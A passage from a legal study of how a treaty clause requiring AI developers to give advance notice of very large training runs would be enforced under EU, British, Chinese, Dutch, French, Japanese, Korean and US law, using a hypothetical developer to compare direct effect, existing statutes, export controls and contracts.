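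The CJEU has not decided whether such statements bind it. The issue arose in *Portugal v Council* because the Council had stated in the preamble to its 1994 decision on the WTO agreements that they were unsuitable for direct use in court. Advocate General Saggio, who advised the judges, called this a mere policy statement. In Saggio's view, one party could not limit a treaty's effects by making a declaration when approving it internally, and the Council could not use ordinary legislation to restrict the courts' powers. The judges reached their own conclusion about WTO law and then noted that it matched the Council's statement.

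Ghazaryan considers whether international law might give the Council's statements more weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a document that one party makes when it concludes a treaty can help to interpret that treaty, but only if the other parties accept the document as related to it. A decision addressed to EU institutions does not obviously meet that condition. Ghazaryan expects the CJEU to keep the final say and treat the Council's view as one factor. Gallo and Labus also think that the Council cannot remove the CJEU's jurisdiction, but they think the judges are unlikely to go against the Council's decision in practice.

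The legal argument against a binding effect is stronger, because an internal decision ranks below the agreement it approves, but the prediction matters more for planning. The AI convention is a poor way to check that prediction, because most of its articles leave governments so much choice that they would probably fail the ordinary test for direct effect anyway. The Council's word "exclusively" would matter for a precise reporting duty, and a developer who wanted to avoid the duty would certainly quote it.

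### The AI Act's duty to notify

EU institutions can exclude a treaty's direct effect because a regulation is a better way to bind private companies. Under Article 288 TFEU, a regulation applies directly in every member state and can impose duties on companies without any national statute. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is a regulation and already contains a notification duty.

As adopted in 2024, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Article 52 requires the provider, the company responsible for the model, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission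 can classify the model on its own initiative.

| | Model clauses | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations in total |
| **Deadline** | 30 days before training starts | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the company learns that it will |
| **Recipient** | Treaty secretariat | European Commission |
| **Coverage** | Every training run above the threshold | General-purpose models placed on the EU market |
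| **Penalty** | None | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Larkfield's run is 30 times the Act's threshold. On the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, it would pass 10^25 operations after about 56 hours, on 3 October. But the company could not wait until 17 October to notify the Commission, because it would have known the planned size much earlier. The Act's preamble notes that companies allocate computing power in advance and can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If Larkfield settled its plan on 1 July, its notice would be due by 15 July, before the treaty's deadline of 1 September. If it settled the plan only a week before training, the Act would let it notify the Commission after the run had begun.

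The Act also adds up the computation used in every stage of building a model, so Larkfield could not avoid the duty by dividing its run into four parts.

According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million, and €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Companies can challenge a fine before the CJEU. Under the Act as adopted, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

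These figures can change. The Commission may adjust the threshold by delegated act, a secondary rule that the European Parliament or the Council can block. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems. A treaty that simply referred to "the threshold in the AI Act" would therefore depend on a number that only one of its parties controlled.

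The Act and the treaty would not cover all the same developers. The Act applies to a Californian company that sells its model in the EU, even if the United States has not joined the treaty. But it generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. If Larkfield trained a model in France only to speed up its own research, it might have no obligations to the Commission, although both model clauses would cover that training run. The EU's declaration on private actors under the AI convention has a similar gap.

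### Both clauses under the EU test

The state-addressed clause would probably not have direct effect, because it calls for a further measure, as the performers' treaty did in the dental practice case. The Étang de Berre judgment could support the opposite view, since the CJEU described the rule in that case too as an obligation on member states, but the Mediterranean protocol itself made discharges subject to authorisation, while this clause only tells governments to create a requirement. Courts would still interpret existing EU law consistently with the treaty where they could, but they could not turn the AI Act's two weeks into a duty to give 30 days' notice.

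A small change in wording would make the Étang de Berre judgment much more useful:

> Training runs above 10^26 operations shall be strictly subject to prior notification to the Secretariat.

This sentence copies the structure of a rule to which the CJEU has already given direct effect, and it names neither developers nor governments. But in the United States, it would be less clear than "a developer shall notify" about who has to act.

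**The company-addressed clause** should pass the wording part of the test, since it is specific and needs no further measure if the treaty also defines a training run. The drafter should leave out the promise that "each Party shall also give effect to it in national law", for the same reason as in the United States. It is harder to predict whether the treaty's nature would allow direct effect. The airline agreements support direct effect because they also contain rules for companies, while the WTO and Kyoto cases are precedents against it for any treaty that leaves disputes and non-compliance to governments. Even if the clause passed both parts, the CJEU would have to accept for the first time that a public authority could enforce an EU agreement against a private company, and the company still could not be fined without legislation.

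The parties could remove most of this uncertainty with the sentence suggested for American courts, which gives the article "the force of law in the territory of each Party" unless a party's constitution requires legislation. EU law does not require legislation for agreements the EU has concluded, so under the *Kupferberg* rule the CJEU would have to apply the article directly. The EU's recent practice suggests that its negotiators would instead ask for a clause denying direct effect. They would find it easier to accept a duty to legislate, and then amend the AI Act to require companies to notify the Commission 30 days before a large training run and the Commission to forward the notice to the Secretariat.

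## How the duty fares in the United Kingdom, China and other countries

By July 2026, no company based in the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Japan or South Korea had trained a model above 10^26 operations, according to the estimates behind *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere were both below that threshold. The count must treat London-based Google DeepMind as part of its American parent. For now, the model clauses would apply in these countries mainly to foreign developers that train in local data centres, as Larkfield might. China is different because its own companies build some of the world's most capable models.

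### The United Kingdom and Canada

British ministers can bind the country to a treaty, but they cannot change domestic law by doing so. The leading authority is a group of appeals decided together in 1989, including *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* and *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v International Tin Council*. Governments had set up the International Tin Council by treaty to steady the price of tin. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and the creditors tried to recover their losses from the member governments. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* explains that this was difficult because Parliament had never implemented the treaty, although a statutory order had given the Council legal privileges in Britain.

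The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected the claims. Lord Oliver held that "a treaty is not part of English law" until Parliament has legislated. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that governments inherited from the monarchy, and these powers do not allow them to change the law. The creditors were claiming rights under the treaty, but the rule also covers obligations, so it would protect Larkfield from both model clauses.

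A statutory order like the one in the tin case could let the Secretariat rent an office in London and sue in British courts, but it would not give the Secretariat a claim against Larkfield.

The UK Supreme Court relied on the same principle in Miller (2017). By eight votes to three, it held that ministers could not give notice of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would change domestic law. If a statute required developers to report for as long as an AI treaty bound the United Kingdom, withdrawing from the treaty would end a duty that Parliament had created. Opponents could then cite Miller to argue that ministers needed Parliament's consent to withdraw.

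In 2015 one Supreme Court judge, Lord Kerr, suggested an exception that would let people enforce human rights treaties against the government without a statute. The Supreme Court rejected the idea in 2021. The exception would have given individuals rights against the state, but it would not have imposed duties on companies.

Parliament has a small role in ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government normally lays a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither House objects. It need not arrange a debate or a vote. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, while an objection from the House of Lords only obliges the government to explain why it wants to go ahead. Completing this procedure would not make the AI treaty domestic law, so British governments usually get the necessary legislation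 through Parliament before they ratify.

No such legislation is expected soon for AI. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, found no AI bill in the government's legislative programme. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, controls on training and mandatory incident reporting.

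Canada inherited the British rule, but its federal government can sign treaties on subjects that only the provinces can regulate. In the 1930s the federal parliament passed three statutes to carry out international labour conventions on hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, struck them down because working conditions were a provincial matter and a treaty could not enlarge the federal parliament's powers. A reporting duty for AI developers would probably fall within federal powers over trade or matters of national concern, but a province that wanted to attract data centres could contest that. A federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

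### China

China's constitution has no general rule on the force of treaties in domestic law, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 (English text in Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023) does little to supply one. Under Article 31, the state "takes due measures to implement and apply" its treaties, but not in ways that undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. "Implement" suggests legislation and "apply" suggests courts, but the article doesn't specify which treaties fall under each. Article 30 more clearly forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, describes this as the first time a Chinese statute has explicitly ranked treaties and the constitution.

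China has a clear rule for "foreign-related" civil and commercial cases, such as contract disputes with a foreign company. If a treaty and Chinese law differ, the judge must apply the treaty, except for any provision on which China has made a reservation. The Supreme People's Court (2023) set out this rule in guidance that took effect in January 2024, extending the approach of statutes on shipping, civil aviation and two other subjects to other cases of this kind. But under Article 7 of the guidance, a judge must not apply a treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

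This would do little to help the clause addressed to companies, because a missing notice gives no customer or business partner a civil claim. Even if the Secretariat managed to frame such a claim, the developer could invoke Article 7 and could easily describe the details of a frontier training run as a security matter.

Outside commercial law, some Chinese courts have refused to apply treaties. China Justice Observer cites a 2018 Chongqing judgment, in a product liability dispute between a consumer and the dairy company Yili, as an example of courts holding that human rights treaties need domestic legislation before courts can apply them. Those treaties are vaguer than a reporting duty, so the comparison is imperfect.

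China's arms-control treaties are a better guide, because they also require companies to disclose sensitive information, and China carries them out through domestic regulations. *中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例* (1995), the State Council's regulations on controlled chemicals, required companies to report what they produced, traded or used, and why. The council issued them in December 1995, sixteen months before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The more detailed rules in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018) link those reports to the treaty. Companies file data through a national system, and the ministry uses the data for the declaration that China owes under the convention. A company that expects to exceed its declared plans for the more dangerous chemicals must report the change at least 20 working days in advance. Companies above the treaty's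 thresholds must also admit international inspectors.

The system is still in use. In 2025 the ministry issued trial standards on deadlines and on how officials check the data, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) that international inspectors had made 710 visits by March that year.

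A drafter could adapt most of this to training runs. The 20-day rule is close to the notice period in the model clauses, and the State Council can issue regulations without waiting for the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The fines would need to be larger. A company that conceals its data or refuses to report faces a fine of at most 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. If Larkfield paid $2 an hour for each of its 100,000 chips, its 70-day run would cost about $336 million, and nobody would change the schedule of a run that size to avoid such a fine. Licensing gives the ministry more power over chemical companies than the fines do. Producers of the more dangerous chemicals need a five-year licence, and applicants must have no record of illegal production, trade or use in the previous five years. China doesn't license training runs in this way.

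China carries out UN sanctions in a similar way. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, the foreign ministry publishes sanctions resolutions in notices, and organisations in China must comply with those notices. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably find the state-addressed clause more familiar, but they might still accept the other wording on the understanding that a regulation would follow.

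### The Netherlands and France

In the Netherlands, France, Japan and South Korea, a treaty can become domestic law once the government has ratified and published it. Parliament must normally approve an important treaty before ratification, so the British concern that ministers could legislate alone has less force. Courts still decide whether a particular provision is suitable for them to apply.

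For the two EU members, these national rules matter mainly if they join the AI treaty without the EU.

Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, published treaty provisions bind everyone if they "may be binding on all persons by virtue of their contents". Article 94 requires courts to set aside any Dutch statute that conflicts with such a provision. In a 1986 case about a railway strike, the Dutch Supreme Court explained that if the treaty's parties did not agree on its domestic effect, a judge asks whether the provision can work as law as it stands or needs the legislature to act. The clause addressed to companies should pass this test because it is specific enough.

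The clause addressed to states has a better chance of applying directly in the Netherlands than in most countries, because of a court ruling on smoking in cafés. Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention provides that "each Party shall adopt and implement" measures that protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch government had exempted small cafés without staff from its smoking ban, and a non-smokers' group sued. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the exemption was invalid. It found the article precise enough to apply directly, even though it was addressed to states and left them some choice of means.

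Without a Dutch reporting law, similar treaty wording would not require Larkfield to report. The café owners' duty came from the Dutch tobacco statute, and the treaty only removed an exception to it. Likewise, if a Dutch reporting law exempted models built for internal research and the treaty did not, a court might strike out the exemption, and Larkfield would then have to report.

In France, Article 55 of the constitution ranks ratified and published treaties above statutes, provided the other party also applies them. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, set out its test for direct effect in 2012, in a case brought by the migrants' rights group GISTI over access to housing. A provision has direct effect if its purpose is not exclusively to govern relations between states and if it needs no further measure to affect private persons. The court added that a provision can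 meet this test even if it names states as the obligated parties.

The clause addressed to companies meets both conditions. The other clause probably fails the second, as it would in EU law, even though the court is generous about wording. Larkfield's lawyers could also use the reciprocity condition in Article 55 to argue that French courts should not apply the duty to an American company if American courts would not apply it to Mistral. If Congress had passed a statute applying the treaty, the United States could cite it in reply.

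### Japan and South Korea

Article 98 of Japan's constitution requires the country to faithfully observe the treaties it has concluded. Japanese courts and officials take this to mean that treaties have domestic force and rank above statutes, but a court may decline to apply a provision that lacks detail. Former soldiers whom the Soviet Union held in Siberian labour camps after the Second World War sued the Japanese government for unpaid wages, relying on the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court rejected the claim because the convention's provisions were not clear and detailed enough for a judge to order payment without legislation.

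A notice is simpler than decades of back pay, so the clause addressed to companies could pass this test if the treaty also defined a training run and the contents of the notice. The question might never reach a judge, because Japanese governments usually check before ratification that domestic law covers everything a treaty requires, and propose legislation if it does not.

South Korea's constitution gives treaties "the same effect as the domestic laws". In 2005 its Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals because it conflicted with the GATT. In 2009 the court refused to let a Chinese tile maker use WTO rules to challenge anti-dumping duties because those rules governed relations between states. The two rulings are hard to reconcile on the wording of the trade agreements alone, but the school meals case involved one public authority challenging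 another's ordinance, while the tile maker was a company claiming rights of its own. A clause that addresses developers by name would avoid the reasoning in the tile case, but the clause addressed to states might not.

### Penalties and the laws that could carry the duty

In most of these countries, a penalty written into the treaty would not be enforceable on its own. In France, only a statute can define serious offences and set their punishments. A Dutch authority can impose an administrative fine only if a statute empowers it to, and Japan also requires a statute for criminal penalties. At most, a Dutch civil court might order Larkfield to send its notice, with a periodic payment if it disobeyed, provided the claimant could show that breaking the treaty was a civil wrong against the claimant.

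South Korea may be an exception. In a 1998 customs case, its Constitutional Court reasoned that a properly concluded and promulgated treaty has the force of a statute, so a treaty that creates a crime or increases a punishment is equivalent to a domestic law that does so. By that reasoning, a treaty that set a precise fine for unreported runs might be enforceable there, although a cautious government would still put the fine in a statute.

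South Korea also has the most suitable AI law outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide duties on AI providers to assess serious risks. South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and its decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the model clauses. Companies whose AI systems exceed the threshold must manage risks and submit the results to the science ministry. The act does not require companies to give notice before training, but the legislature could add that requirement without creating a new threshold or regulator.

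Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 would need more changes, because it calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some providers to file information with regulators, but they cover only services offered to the public, so a company can train a model without being subject to them.

| Country | Is the company-addressed clause law on ratification? | Can anyone enforce it without a new law? | Which AI law of 2025 or 2026 could carry it? |
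|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | No | None |
| Canada | No | No | None at federal level |
| China | Unsettled; probably not | Very unlikely | None suitable; a State Council regulation could create the duty |
| Netherlands | Probably, once published | Perhaps by civil court order; no fine | None of its own; the EU's AI Act of 2024, if amended |
| France | Probably, once published | Uncertain; no criminal penalty | None of its own; the EU's AI Act of 2024, if amended |
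| Japan | Possibly, if detailed enough | Uncertain; no criminal penalty | AI Promotion Act (2025), with penalties added |
| South Korea | Probably, with the rank of a statute | Uncertain; the clause sets no fine | AI Framework Act (in force 2026), with advance notice added |

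## Existing powers and contracts as ways to bind developers without a new statute

Ratifying a treaty seldom gives a government the power to fine Larkfield, and a legislature may take years to grant that power. Governments that want reports sooner can look for the power in existing statutes or persuade developers to sign contracts. A US president can also try to conclude the agreement without the Senate.

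### What a president can promise alone

From 1939 to 1989, the United States concluded 11,698 executive agreements and 702 Senate-approved treaties, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, an extract from a draft chapter of the Restatement. But presidents seldom rely on their constitutional powers alone. A study of agreements made between 1946 and 1972 found that 88.3% rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2% on an earlier treaty and 5.5% only on the president's authority. A president who could not win two-thirds of the Senate for an AI treaty might ask both houses to approve it by simple majorities, but that would be new legislation. Without new legislation, the president has to rely on the Constitution or on older laws.

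The main Supreme Court decision on this authority is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an engineering company, claimed about $3.4 million from Iran for work on a planned nuclear power station, and an American court had frozen Iranian bank assets to secure the claim. In January 1981 President Carter agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal, and Iran released the 52 Americans it was holding hostage. The company argued that the president had no power to take its case out of court.

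The Court ruled against Dames & Moore. A statute on economic emergencies allowed the president to lift the freeze and transfer the assets. No statute clearly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but presidents had settled claims against foreign governments since 1799, and Congress had accepted the practice. The judges stressed that their decision was narrow and did not give presidents a general power to settle claims.

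*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI case because it concerned a duty on companies to disclose information. California required insurers operating there to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could find unpaid claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion Deutschmarks. The federal government preferred insurers to disclose policies voluntarily through an international commission. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with the federal government's approach and could not be enforced.

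Neither decision would help a president impose a reporting duty on Larkfield. In *Dames & Moore*, the agreement moved a company's claim to another forum and did not regulate how the company ran its business. Presidents have no long practice of regulating American companies' conduct at home through agreements with foreign governments. In *Garamendi*, an executive agreement removed a reporting duty that a state had created and put no federal duty in its place. If a president made an agreement that favoured voluntary notices from AI developers, a company could even cite *Garamendi* against a state law that made notices compulsory. *Medellín* later confined the claims-settlement cases to the settlement of claims.

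Presidents have also met resistance when they tried to stretch this power. In 2011 the Obama administration signed an agreement against counterfeit goods and at first said the president could conclude it alone, partly because American law would not have to change. After members of Congress objected, the administration argued instead that earlier copyright statutes had implicitly approved the agreement. A reporting duty on developers would change American law, so the administration's original argument could not be used to justify it.

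On its own, an executive agreement binds only the United States. The other parties could complain if no reports arrived, but Larkfield would have no legal duty to submit them. The agreement may also be short-lived. The ALI Adviser notes that presidents often claim the authority to end executive agreements themselves.

### What Congress has to be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to report executive agreements to Congress, but not to get its approval. Under amendments applied since October 2023, the Secretary of State sends congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list of agreements with their texts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the list includes agreements the United States has signed that are not yet in force. Congress therefore has time to object.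 It has sometimes barred presidents from joining certain kinds of agreement without the Senate's approval or a statute.

The Secretary must also describe the legal authority for each agreement in detail, including the specific section of the statute or Constitution. The department publishes most agreements and these explanations within 120 days, with exceptions that include classified agreements. Larkfield's lawyers would look first at the explanation for an AI agreement. If it cited only the president's power over the "conduct of foreign relations", they could safely advise that the agreement placed no duty on the company. If it cited a statute that authorises compulsory reports, they would need to examine it more closely.

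The amended act also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, including those made with foreign "non-state actors". The State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on military uses of AI under this rule. A non-binding promise by several governments to exchange notices about training runs would probably have to be reported too. It could be exempt if the government made it under the authorities of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because the definition excludes such instruments.

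### The reporting order of 2023

The United States has already used an existing statute to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in both model clauses. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from companies when the reports are necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. The Commerce Department had long used this section to survey defence suppliers.

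Under the order, companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, who held the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity.

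In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported runs above the threshold that were under way or planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. If Larkfield had planned in May to start a run in October, the run would have appeared in its July report, well before the treaty's deadline of 1 September. If it had instead decided on the run in August, its next report might have come after training began.

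President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had issued a final rule. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because revoking the order would not have repealed the rule. The new administration would have had to issue a second rule to repeal it, normally after at least 30 days for public comment.

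Revoking the order did not change section 705, but that section, like most of the Defense Production Act, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections, and section 705 is not among them. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 2026, then to September, and then to 11 December 2026 in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also let the president give government contracts priority only in declared emergencies, but that power is separate from the power to collect information.

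While the act is in force, section 705 is probably the best existing American basis for a reporting duty. A president could promise notice of large runs in an executive agreement, then issue an order under section 705 to collect the information from companies. The company would have to report to the Commerce Department, and the United States would have to notify the Secretariat, which fits the clause addressed to states well.

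The legal basis would still have gaps. The reports must serve the act's purposes, which concern national defence, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The government could defend requiring reports about AI that might help someone attack critical infrastructure, but it would be harder to defend requiring reports only because a treaty called for them. The government would also have trouble forwarding the reports to the Secretariat. If Larkfield asked for confidential treatment, section 705 would bar the government from disclosing the information unless the president determined that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence.

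The penalty is also small for a company. The Commerce Department's surveys under the section warn of a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Larkfield's managers would probably take the threat of prison seriously even if the fine did not worry them. The company could not opt out while the order lasted. Training abroad might not exempt it either, because the 2024 proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, though not clearly their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

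### Export controls and the models Anthropic withdrew

In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, then used a compulsory power against one developer. Its executive order of 2 June told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

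Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations that used Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

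The Commerce Department regularly uses such "is informed" letters to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that earlier letters mostly concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, and calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The department cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The regulation covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

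It is doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on those answers. But the export rules control a program's human-readable source code when a foreigner in the United States receives it, and exempt the machine-readable version, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The argument that use is not export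 therefore seems strong, at least for users inside the United States.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The export-control statute exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to make this kind of argument.

On 26 June a second company, OpenAI, limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of export controls has made the framework voluntary "in name only". OpenAI described its decision as a short-term step towards wider access, and outsiders cannot tell how much the letter to Anthropic influenced it. Either way, this kind of cooperation would be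 a poor basis for a treaty duty, because the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so the other parties could not check what American developers had agreed to report.

Export controls could implement part of a treaty duty if the department put reporting conditions in its licences. For example, a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in France might require the operator to report every run above 10^26 operations. The department could enforce this by refusing further licences, and wilful violations of export-control law are punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Larkfield could avoid the condition by giving up the chips.

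The same law would be much less useful in California, where Larkfield needs no export licence to buy American chips or to train a model with American staff. A duty to report before training would have to depend on something the company did later, such as releasing the model abroad, or on whether foreign engineers worked on the model. The 2018 export-control act has no expiry date, which makes it more durable than the Defense Production Act. But an administration can quickly impose and lift a requirement that depends on a letter, as it did with the controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days.

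### The seabed miners' contracts

A treaty body can bind a company directly if the company signs a contract with it. The International Seabed Authority, which the UN law of the sea convention created, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. A private company that wants to explore there needs a sponsoring state that is party to the convention and a contract, usually for 15 years, with the Authority. Under the convention, these minerals are the common heritage of mankind, so no single state can grant rights to them.

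The contract covers much of what an AI treaty would need. The company must file an annual report on its work and accept inspections. The Authority can impose financial penalties and, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or end the contract. Disputes about the contract go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The company can leave by giving up its rights under the contract, but it remains liable for obligations it incurred before leaving.

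Sponsoring states still need national law alongside the contract. In 2010 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which was sponsoring a mining company, worried that it might be liable for damage it could not afford. It proposed asking the Chamber what sponsoring states must do. The Chamber held in its advisory opinion of February 2011 that they must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures to make their companies comply. A state that has done this is not liable merely because the company causes damage. A private agreement between the state and the company cannot replace these measures, partly because other countries could not check it from public sources. Tonga and Nauru passed seabed mining statutes in the following years.

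A drafter could copy this for AI by having each developer sign a reporting contract with the Secretariat. The contract would establish that the company had accepted the duty to report. The Secretariat could then sue for breach without having to show that the treaty itself created a claim, although a national court would still need to recognise its capacity to sue. But governments would need laws that stopped companies from training large models without a contract, because a developer with something to hide would otherwise not sign.

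Recent American policy on seabed mining shows how a company can avoid such a system. The United States has not joined the convention, and a 1980 statute lets its government license mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences, and within days an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for rights in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the company already held exploration contracts with the Authority. That July, the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

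The Authority can at least threaten to withdraw a company's exclusive rights, which matter to a miner that must persuade banks to finance a ship. An AI secretariat would have less to withdraw. Larkfield trains on its own chips on national territory, so it doesn't need an international body's permission unless governments decide that it does. If one large country stayed outside the treaty and let developers train without contracts, some would probably move their training runs there.

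### Voluntary commitments and the Microsoft agreement

AI companies have so far made softer commitments. In July 2023 seven developers made promises to the White House that included testing their models before release and sharing information about risks. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Sixteen companies made another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris Call of November 2026 takes the same approach.

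A company can usually leave such a commitment by changing its policy. Customers and investors may object, and a consumer protection agency could treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if the promise was specific enough to break. If Larkfield promised to report "significant" runs, it could dispute which runs were significant. A promise to notify the Secretariat 30 days before every run above 10^26 operations would be easier to check, though a court might still find that nobody had a contract to enforce.

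Voluntary arrangements can still produce information. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to models before release since 2024, and other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The institute argues that the federal government can meet its goals through such arrangements, without coercive powers. This is plausible for tests that companies find useful, but less convincing for reports about a training run that a company would rather hide from its rivals or a foreign government.

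Governments can also make a reporting promise enforceable by writing it into their contracts for AI services. If Larkfield sold its models to federal agencies under such a contract, the agencies could end the contract or claim damages if the company failed to report. Larkfield could escape the reporting duty by giving up that business when the contract ended. However, a president who used procurement to regulate the whole industry could expect lawsuits. Federal courts blocked much of a 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, in several cases because they found that it went beyond the president's purchasing powers.

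In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement shows that an international organisation can deal directly with an AI developer, but it isn't a treaty and doesn't make Microsoft a party to the Council's AI convention. It is also much weaker than the seabed miners' contracts, which include deadlines, inspections and penalties.

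| Route | Who is bound | Who enforces it | How a company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement alone | The United States | Other parties, through diplomacy | It was never bound |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Companies that the order covers | US government, through the courts | It cannot while the order and the act are in force |
| Condition in an export licence | Companies that need the licence | US Commerce Department and prosecutors | It gives up the licensed exports |
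| Seabed-style contract | Companies that sign | Treaty body and a tribunal, supported by national law | It gives up its rights under the contract |
| Government purchasing contract | Suppliers that sign | The government as customer | It stops selling to the government |
| Voluntary commitment | Usually nobody, legally | Public pressure; perhaps a consumer agency | It changes its policy |

A treaty could encourage developers to sign reporting contracts by requiring each party to license exports of advanced AI chips only to data centres whose users had signed one with the Secretariat. Larkfield would then have a commercial reason to sign before training in France, and the United States might be able to apply the condition under its existing export-control law. For a data centre in California, Congress would have to give the government a similar power over chips that stay in the country.

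## Writing the national law that carries the duty

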